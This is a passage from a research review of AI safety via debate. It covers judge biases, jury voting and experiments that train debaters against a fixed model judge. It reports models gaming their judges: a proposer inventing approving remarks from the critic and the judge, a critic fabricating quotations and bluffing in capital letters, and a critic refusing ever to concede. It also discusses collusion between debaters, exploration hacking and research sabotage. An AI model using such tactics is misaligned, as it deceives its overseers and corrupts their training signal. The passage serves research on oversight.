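Even a judge without a prior belief may respond to how a debater presents the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The researchers rewrote either the correct or the incorrect side's argument and rebuttal in one of four styles, producing 64 altered debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 people then judged one debate.

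| Style | Change to the argument | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Uses early information to frame the case | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Uses flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Uses technical or legal language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Runs longer and adds a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
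| All four together | – | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

A shift of 8.6 points would raise a side's win rate from 50% to about 59%. No single style had a significant effect, and the data cannot show whether one works better than another.

The selection method probably made the combined effect larger. Liu and colleagues showed every altered debate to six model judges and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed away from it. They rewrote the rest until those passed too. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The experiment is good evidence that style can sway people, but it doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if the opponent could reply. The debaters also used these styles because they were instructed to, and it is unclear whether training against a judge would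 teach them the same tricks.

Spotting the style seems to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. More careful readers may be better at both tasks, so neither result proves that a warning or a checklist would improve verdicts.

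Speaking order appeared to matter more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story kept the same order throughout, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two stories in one order and the two in the other. These judges leaned towards the first speaker, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the second in the earlier debates on moral questions. Letting the debaters speak simultaneously, or showing each debate to different judges in both orders, removes the need to guess which way a judge leans.

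### When a majority vote helps

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might be better than one judge. Whether a majority vote helps depends on how often the judges are right and whether they make the same mistakes. The table gives the accuracy of a majority vote under three assumptions.

| Judges | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
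| Each right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Each right 40% of the time, with independent errors | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Each right 70% of the time, but all wrong together on a fifth of the questions | 70% | 77% | 80% |

Voting makes a panel more accurate than its individual judges if they are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. In the last row, all the judges share a misconception that leads them to the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions, so adding judges cannot raise the panel's accuracy above 80%.

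Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, express the effect of shared errors with a formula. For K judges who each err with probability ε, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to:

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, a panel of three judges has a third of the variance of a single judge. If ρ is 0.8, a panel of three still has 87% of that variance and a panel of seven has 83%, so adding four more judges barely reduces it.

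Laddha and colleagues tested this with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The judges were given the reference answer and decided whether solutions to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five judges, the best was right 89.61% of the time and the worst 88.82%. The best jury's gain of 0.06 points is smaller than the sampling error, and it comes from picking the best of ten juries after seeing the results. Each jury also cost about three times as much to run as one judge.

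Averaging scores has another risk. According to *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky), the standard way of polling a panel of models lets a single corrupted judge bias the result without limit. If two judges score an answer 6 and 7 and a malfunctioning third gives it 100, the average is about 38, but the median is 7. In a vote, the faulty judge would have cast only one of the three votes.

### Weighing people's votes by confidence

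UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda asks whether developers could get better training signals by giving more weight to confident raters. In the simplest version, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 90 would outvote two judges with a confidence of 40 each.

Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read and judged the same debate, and counted the votes in each group.

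| Method | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 groups (43.1%) | 45 groups (62.5%) |
| Weighted vote | 33 groups (45.8%) | 47 groups (65.3%) |

Weighted voting reached the highest accuracy of any method tested with people. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but this rise is an effect of the debate, since majority voting also gained 14 correct groups. Weighted voting was correct for only two more groups than majority voting, both before and after the debate. Voting itself also added little, since individuals in the conditions that supplied these groups were right between 54% and 63% of the time after a debate. The participants had judged alone and were grouped only in the analysis.

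The results also show that a shared misconception makes a majority vote less accurate. After the debate, the majority vote was right 83% of the time in groups where most members had started with a true general belief, compared with 42% in groups where most had started with a false one.

### Discussion can spread an error

Discussion before voting, which could let judges correct one another, did not make them more accurate in another of Carro and colleagues' conditions. People who had read the same debate discussed it online for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person instead discussed the debate with two models, each arguing for one of the claims, accuracy did not change significantly (54.3% before and 57.1% after).

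Panels of models did worse when they had to agree. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some told to hold the true belief and some the false one, were right 49% of the time after the debate and 44% after a discussion that had to end in consensus. Judges in the minority changed their answers in 54% of cases, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. When consensus was not required, minority judges still changed their answers three times as often as majority judges.

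In these three-copy panels without a consensus rule, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The lone judges that were right switched more often even though they were, on average, slightly more confident than those that were wrong. Laddha and colleagues also found that discussion lowered accuracy in every set-up they tried. They suspect that a bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives models little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right.

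Mixed panels were the exception. Carro and colleagues built panels of seven judges from five different models and gave each judge a demographic persona. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of Claude. In the mixed panels, minorities that were wrong switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities that were right. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from the different models or the personas. Panels of seven and panels of three did not differ significantly in accuracy. All these panels also included judges that had been given false beliefs, and most of the commercial models did far better when they judged alone without assigned beliefs.

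### Juries with different blind spots

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues summarise it, a dishonest debater can win a recursive debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a jury whose members err in different ways may reduce this risk, but a jury of any size with shared biases would not.

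Suppose each of three judges wrongly accepts a tenth of all false claims. If they all accept the same tenth, a majority vote accepts it too. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly accepts only 2.8% of false claims. A debater then has fewer errors to exploit but can still look for a claim among that 2.8% and steer the debate to it. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to test a jury on the worst claims that a debater can reach. The evidence from mixed panels does not come from such a test, because Carro and colleagues assigned the claims in advance, so their debaters could not search for ones that would fool the jury.

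Voudouris and colleagues also leave open how well judges' confidence tracks their accuracy, whether juries should deliberate, and whether they should include both people and models. Carro and colleagues' results tentatively favour separate votes over discussion among similar judges. They did not test voting by mixed panels, which may be the most promising combination.

### Allowing for errors that nobody has found

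All available judges may share some errors. UK AISI's safety case sketch suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people are likely to misjudge, but this requires knowing which types those are. Irving (2025) proposes a way to deal with errors when nobody knows where they are, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for UK AISI's alignment team.

The proposal assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, and gives the critic power over that fraction:

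1. The critic chooses a rule R that marks certain questions. It may mark at most a fraction ε of them.
2. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, the critic can replace the person's answer with any other.
3. The proposer has to win the debate in spite of these changes.

With R(x) = 1 for a marked question x, and questions drawn from a distribution μ, the limit on the critic is:

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε

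If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win exactly when there is an argument for its claim that would still hold if any such fraction of the answers were wrong. The critic only has to look for a set of possible errors that would overturn the conclusion, without knowing which answers are really wrong.

Suppose the claim is again that most of nine studies show that a drug works, and people find that six do. If the critic can change one of these findings, five studies still support the claim and the proposer wins. If the critic can change two, only four support it and the proposer loses, even if people made no mistakes. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims in exchange for protection against undiscovered errors.

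How many findings the critic can change depends on which questions count towards the limit. If μ covers a million questions that people ordinarily face and ε is 0.1%, the critic can mark 1,000 of them, including all nine about the drug. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, raised this problem using the example of whether a particular computer program ever stops running. The relevant answers are such a tiny share of all answers about programs that the critic could rewrite them all.

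Counting only the questions that trained debaters put to people would limit the critic more. But debaters may steer towards strange questions that people often get wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary questions would not guarantee a low one in debates. Developers can observe the trained debaters to see which questions arise, but Irving points out that the limit on human error is still an assumption either way.

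The rule R would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests using a saved copy of the critic instead, as in cross-examination. The copy is asked whether it would mark a given question, and is reset after every answer so that it cannot adapt. Sampling questions from μ shows whether it marks too many. The copy would have to find a good strategy before the debate begins, which could be very difficult, and Irving did not yet know how to let it do this gradually.

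Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes provide better answers, and comparing these with ordinary judges' answers gives some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work and then lower it a little. Irving was not enthusiastic about this option, because it sets the margin for error by how cautious developers can be while keeping the debates useful, and people may make more mistakes than that margin allows.

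## Training debaters against a fixed judge

In a single debate, a debater can exploit a judge's error only if the debater happens to make an argument that triggers it. Training gives the debater thousands of attempts against the same judge and rewards every attempt that works. The value of debate training therefore depends on whether debaters learn to give better answers before they learn to fool the judge.

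### The training loop

In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both debaters, with a different prompt for each role. One pass through the loop has four steps:

1. The model writes a solution as the proposer.
2. The same model reads that solution and writes a critique as the critic.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times. Each debater's reward is its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer pay 0.75 and 0.25.
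4. Training makes the better-paid responses more likely, and the next debate uses the updated model.

The judge is frozen, so training never changes it. To work out which responses deserve credit, the training program picks one turn at random, has the model write several versions of it, and plays out the rest of the debate from each. Suppose four critiques of the same solution receive rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00. A typical training method compares each reward with the average, 0.50, and makes the first two critiques less likely and the fourth more likely, even if the fourth is false.

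The training loop does not use the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues chose maths problems with known answers, but used them only to measure what the model had learned.

### Why training finds the judge's errors

A wrong solution that wins all eight votes gets the same reward as a right one. If the judge votes for some kinds of wrong solutions more often than others, the model will gradually write more of those kinds.

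Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect with small models and school maths problems, without a critic. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained against a judge twice its size. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 90% of the model's answers to new problems, up from 69%, but the share of correct answers fell from 61% to 59%. When Wang rewarded the same model for matching the known answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

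The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent and nearly right. For example, a judge almost five times the model's size accepted an answer in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Kenton and colleagues say judge hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang's results suggest that the judge's ability matters at least as much. Across 12 judge-model pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. But almost all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

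Some of a judge's errors may never affect training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that training reinforces behaviour that exploits a flaw only if the model already produces that behaviour and the judge rewards it. Multiplying how often the model produces the behaviour by how often the judge rewards it therefore predicts which flaw the model will exploit first.

When a model learns a trick for impressing the judge, the trick tends to work on new problems too. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, models rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on practised ones. The gap was smaller for models rewarded by the judge, probably because a way of impressing the judge helps with nearly all problems, while a mathematical technique helps only with certain ones. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that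 a model trained strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Debate adds an opponent who gains by pointing out those flaws.

### Early training on hidden texts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gave the first evidence that training debaters could help a judge. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to argue assigned sides of questions about stories that the judge, a specially trained version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher after the debaters' training. Training consultants to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

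After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants' arguments side by side, neither written in reply to the other, so refutation contributed little. The debaters had mainly learned to supply evidence that the judge lacked. Because they did not choose their answers, the experiment could not show whether debate improves a model's answers.

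### Google DeepMind's results

Kenton and colleagues tested this in their August 2026 study. The debaters were a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems, half for training and half for testing, resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

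The baseline was RLAIF without a critic. A third version used RLVR to show roughly how well the model could do with perfect rewards.

| Training | What decides the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | The known answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and perfect ones:

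(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is less certain than the improvement itself. If debate's peak had been half a point lower or higher, it would have been 34% or 56%, and the upper end of the gap comes from a single run. The analysis gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is overconfident because the analysis treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

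After the peak, the judge's MCC fell steadily under RLAIF, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. Under debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer needs known answers to see when accuracy peaks, and a developer who had them could train on them instead.

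Training was also slower with debate. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch of debates trained the proposer. This may explain some of the delay in hacking, so the text the models learned to write is better evidence that the critic made a difference.

### What the models learned to write

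Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same training and became more superficial.

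One published solution is to a problem about a secretary who receives nine letters in numerical order, each placed on top of a pile, and always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 could remain, giving 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and that letter 9 would always come next. The proposer then added invented remarks in which the critic found no flaws and the judge called the logic clean.

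The judge accepted 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the total is:

Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704, for k from 0 to 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven. A critic that said only "letter 9 might arrive later" would have given the judge what it needed.

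With a real critic, the proposer did not develop the same habit of impersonation, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which often convinced the judge, and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it almost never did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because conceding earned no reward.

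Win rates can stay steady while both debaters improve, so Kenton and colleagues tested for learning by having proposers debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for about the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through strategies, with each new one beating the last and old ones returning.

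### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the weakened judge from the debate about x^y = y^x. This judge was much easier to hack. Its MCC held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the proposer could also reply to the critique. The accuracy of the proposer's solutions followed the same order.

Accuracy under the weakened judge with a rebuttal nearly matched accuracy under the normal judge without one. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate, which suggests that keeping a judge from getting worse may matter more than how good it is initially. The rebuttal did not help with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues found much the same for one-off verdicts.

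The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed with the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and put its claims in bold and capital letters. When the proposer could reply, it used capitals and accusations too. Even so, the judge's short verdicts focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

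### Debaters told to mislead

Another test prompted the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. The proposer obeyed at first, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in front of the judge. As training went on, it ignored the prompt and solved the problems, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. Kenton and colleagues think this happened because it is easier to win with a correct solution. Debate again outperformed RLAIF.

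With the weakened judge, the critic was also told to mislead by defending wrong solutions and inventing flaws in correct ones. The critic still invented flaws after training, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts.

A prompt is a mild test of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The models had no reason of their own to follow the instruction, and they stopped following it when it lowered their reward. A model that had acquired a lasting motive to deceive during earlier training might try to keep that motive.

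### Word limits

Every debate run in the table needed a limit on the critic to succeed. In preliminary runs without one, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, because losing regardless of what it wrote gave it no way to learn which of its solutions were better.

Kenton and colleagues tried limiting the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words. The critic lost reward in proportion to any excess, but it could reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The limits did not apply to the proposer's solution.

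The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution that the proposer can no longer change. Kenton and colleagues see some benefit in this, since only a very convincing solution will survive. But they conclude that with current models and protocols, a critic will hack the judge by default unless something restrains it. A word limit is a crude restraint because it limits a careful explanation of a subtle error as much as a bluff. It works when the error is a wrong root of a cubic equation, which the critic can point out in one sentence, but it might not work when the error is a hidden assumption in a long research argument.

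The judge also limited what the critic could learn. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the known answers to train critics on a fixed set of solutions. A critic rewarded for giving the right verdict itself learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to give the right verdict improved only slowly. The critic's model could evidently tell many right solutions from wrong ones, but the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade.

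### Changes that did not help

Kenton and colleagues also tried four other ways to reduce hacking:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The judge picks the better of two solutions | Faster hacking than RLAIF |
| The proposer writes short, numbered steps | Lower peak accuracy than RLAIF, then a faster decline |
| A debate can end in a draw | Similar to RLAIF or worse |
| The critic is a separate model that does not learn | Similar to RLAIF or worse |

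Neither comparing two solutions nor numbering the steps of a solution involves a critic. When comparing two solutions, the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness, even though seeing both might be expected to make a wrong one easier to spot. Numbered steps should have been easier to check, but the format may have distracted the proposer from the mathematics.

The last two come from preliminary debate experiments. Kenton and colleagues take the fixed critic's failure as a sign that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The evidence for this is weak, and two other experiments complicate it.

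### Better proposals before a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a concurrent one in which the critic did hack the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model debated problems from MATH, an older set of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the shorter format, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then answered the critique, and the critic replied a final time.

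Proposals improved throughout training. With the Llama judge, their accuracy ended up between that of a model trained without a critic and one trained on the known answers. In the longer format, however, the judge's verdicts got sharply worse after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution wrong in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed that the solution looked right, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A copy of the 30-billion-parameter model did better as the judge, but it too rejected more correct solutions as training went on.

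Proposals can improve under such a judge as long as it still rejects wrong solutions more often than right ones. Suppose it accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the proposer's attempts at a problem are right, the average reward is 0.125, with right attempts earning 0.075 more and wrong ones 0.075 less. Training therefore still favours right answers, although the judge's verdicts are only 57.5% accurate. This difference in reward disappears if the critic persuades the judge to reject everything, which is close to what happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits.

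An overly harsh critic therefore slows learning but, unlike one that accepts wrong answers, does not necessarily push it in the wrong direction. These results come from one set of runs with a single random seed, so they are better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

### Selecting the best of many arguments

Training debaters is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tried a cheaper substitute. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no further training, write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination. Selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge imitates the pressure of training.

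To imitate moderate pressure, the researchers calculated what would happen if the debater drew n solutions at random from the pool of N and submitted the one with the highest score. The solution ranked r, counting up from the worst, is chosen with probability:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single random draw. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, selects the critiques that most damage each solution. The proposer is therefore looking for the solution that survives the strongest critique:

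max over solutions a, min over critiques c: J(a, c)

where J is the judge's probability that the proposer is right.

The group tested 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. Without a critic, selecting the judge's favourite programs raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so even this mild pressure was enough to exploit the judge. Adding a critic reversed the effect in programming and reduced it in formal mathematics. Adding a rebuttal improved results further in programming and the puzzles but worsened them in formal mathematics.

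The proposer was also given room to think for the length of a full debate. This extra thinking did not account for debate's gains in programming and the puzzles, but in formal mathematics it worked better than debate.

Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference: a critique chosen at random protected the judge about as well as the most damaging of ten. Arcadia Alignment does not regard this as settled, because the measurements become noisier as selection gets stricter, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

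### Why the three results differ

The results of all three experiments suggest that a critic can improve the proposer's answers compared with training or selecting on the judge's verdict alone. The results differ on whether the judge stays reliable and whether the critic needs to learn.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the first disagreement to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the stronger judge could already assess most of the solutions, so the model had little left to learn except persuasion. Kenton and colleagues think this is also why that experiment limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened them artificially. Their own debaters had harder problems and could reason at greater length.

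Word limits are at least as plausible an explanation. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, perhaps 550 words, while Google DeepMind's critic could write at most 150 words. Without a limit, Google DeepMind's critic also hacked the judge. Speaking last cannot be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's most successful runs. No experiment has changed only the length limit or only the difficulty, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

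The disagreement over trained critics may come from the difference between training and selection. Selection works on one problem at a time and can only choose from what the model already writes. Training, unlike selection, can teach a model to use the same trick on every problem, as Google DeepMind's proposer did with its invented remarks from the judge. A fixed critic may therefore be good enough against a proposer that picks the best of ten answers, but fail against one that learns what the critic overlooks over thousands of training steps.

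Arcadia Alignment's critics also had no private reasoning. They often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which made the judge less likely to accept it. The judge gave its verdict in a single token, without reasoning first. Both restrictions could hide the benefit of a better critic.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues do not require the critic to be honest, because they deploy only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They think a solution that withstands such an opponent is more likely to be right.

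The experiments give this argument some support. Proposals improved even when the Qwen critic condemned all of them, and even when Google DeepMind's critic was told to mislead a weakened judge. In both cases, right answers were still easier to defend than wrong ones.

Unlike the critic, a lawyer works under rules of evidence that a judge can enforce. Kenton and colleagues concede that their critic fell short of the comparison with a lawyer, since it often used capital letters and demanded that the judge rule in its favour. If the judge responds to these tactics as strongly as to real errors, the critic has less incentive to look for real errors, and the judge is no more likely to reject a wrong solution than a right one.

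A more serious objection is that the critic remains part of the deployed model. The proposer and critic are the same model, which has spent half of its training learning to attack solutions, sometimes by making things up. Kenton and colleagues' main reason for using debate is that rewarding bad behaviour in training can lead to wider misalignment. For example, a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests may learn to act as if the end justifies the means. Rewarding a critic for fabricated quotations could have a similar effect. The fabrication may stay confined to the critic role, but the experiments measured only the model's accuracy at maths, not its honesty elsewhere. Using separate models for the two roles would avoid the problem but require twice the memory.

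A dishonest critic is also of little use in the full debates that Kenton and colleagues would occasionally run at deployment. If the critic objects to every answer, it can expose bad behaviour only if the judge can tell its valid objections from the rest.

### What debate training takes for granted

UK AISI's safety case sketch sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a model trained by debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. UK AISI rests the case on four claims:

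1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by any change of strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

The first claim requires both debaters to try to win, but trying can be defined in more than one way. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, compare two definitions, one based on a debater's loss and the other on its regret. Loss is the number of debates it loses, and regret is the number it loses but could have won.

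Suppose the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round and are told the judge's verdict but not the true answer. The proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. If it uses the strong argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic says. If it uses the weak one, the judge agrees with the critic. The proposer isn't told which argument is strong, so it keeps the same answer and argument until it loses, then tries another combination.

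In the worst case, the proposer already has the right answer and the strong argument, and the critic loses every round whatever it does. All critics therefore have the same worst-case loss, including one that always agrees with the proposer. But the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic always agrees, the proposer then wins and repeats the wrong answer forever, so the expected number of wrong answers over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. A critic that minimises regret always objects, because it might win, and this keeps the expected number of wrong answers to at most 1.5 however many rounds there are.

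Lechner and colleagues prove a general version of this:

wrong answers ≤ proposer's regret + critic's regret

Whenever the proposer gives a wrong answer, one of the debaters has lost a round it could have won. If both learn to stop losing such rounds, the proposer will stop giving wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues' training compares several critiques of one solution, which has a somewhat similar effect because the critic learns nothing from a solution that no critique can beat.

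Debaters can sometimes learn faster by cooperating than by competing, though. Lechner and colleagues give another example, in which opposing debaters can be wrong half the time while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once, and suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. But the cooperating debaters in their example both aim to answer correctly, and two real models might cooperate to get a wrong answer accepted.

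Debate training assumes that debaters do not collude in this way. Since one debater's gain is the other's loss, a critic that lets a wrong answer pass gives up reward. A model that cared about something beyond the current debate might give up that reward anyway, and it would be cooperating with a copy of itself. Kenton and colleagues rely on starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and on training them so that colluding does not increase their reward. Their test with two misleading prompts comes closest to checking this assumption, because they told the critic to defend the proposer's wrong answers. Training overcame those instructions, but the test did not show whether it would overcome a model's own settled plan to collude.

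Debaters must also explore, because training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model could preserve a bad habit by never trying the alternative, which is called exploration hacking. In experiments with small models on question-answering tasks, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that models that held back recovered good performance more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

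UK AISI does not know how to guarantee enough exploration but suggests several approaches. A developer could sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debaters are missing. A developer could also keep the proposer fixed and continue training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Kenton and colleagues' debates between earlier and later versions of the model are a weak form of this test. The results suggest that both debaters had stopped improving, but a strategy that the model avoided throughout training would not appear in any version.

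The second claim depends on the judge, and there is a theoretical reason for caution. Lechner and colleagues studied how wrong verdicts affect cooperating debaters. If the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes over a long run. Debaters are more vulnerable because they never see the true answer, so a wrong verdict can mislead them about many later questions. The result describes specially constructed worst cases, and debaters may do better in practice.

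To support the third claim, UK AISI would continue debate training throughout deployment, so that the model faces the same incentives as before. The fourth claim restricts where the model could be used. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre that the developers reset about every 12 hours. UK AISI argues that a few errors could not cause a disaster in that setting, even if every remaining error were as harmful as possible. The argument would fail for a system that could do irreparable harm in one step.

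UK AISI does not think anyone can yet turn this sketch into a strong safety case. Under its plan, the agent's final research paper would go through several debates, and the developers would use it only if it passed them all. The plan depends heavily on the judge, because repeating the debate does not help if the judge consistently accepts a particular kind of error.

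## Making a model judge harder to mislead

If a judge keeps accepting the same kind of error, a developer can change how the judge reaches its verdicts, train it further, or control what it reads. Each change corrects some errors and leaves others, and most make every verdict more expensive.

### Committing to an answer first

A judge that reads a finished answer may check only whether it looks right. To prevent this, the developer can have the judge write its own answer first and accept the proposer's only if the two match. In the problem about x^y = y^x, the judge would have to arrive at 529 itself before accepting the proposer's 529.

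Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried this on a model that had learned to exploit its judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school maths problems and judged its own answers, and training favoured the answers it accepted. Zhou stopped the model from reasoning at length so that it would get most problems wrong. Training raised the judge's pass rate on new problems from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers that the judge accepted had become shorter and were neatly set out, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

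Zhou then had the same judge assess the trained model's wrong answers in four ways:

| What the judge does | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | 0.906 |
| Follows an instruction to recompute the answer and reject it if unsure | 0.719 |
| Writes its own answer, then compares | 0.012 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 0.010 |

The first and last figures come from a test of 1,319 problems. The middle two come from 128 problems, about 90 of which the model had answered wrongly, so 0.012 corresponds to roughly one accepted wrong answer.

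Adding more judges helped much less. One panel used three judges from different model families and accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers in one training run and 65% on average over three runs. Shared errors limit larger panels too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent ones.

Zhou explains the result with a simple bound:

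false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

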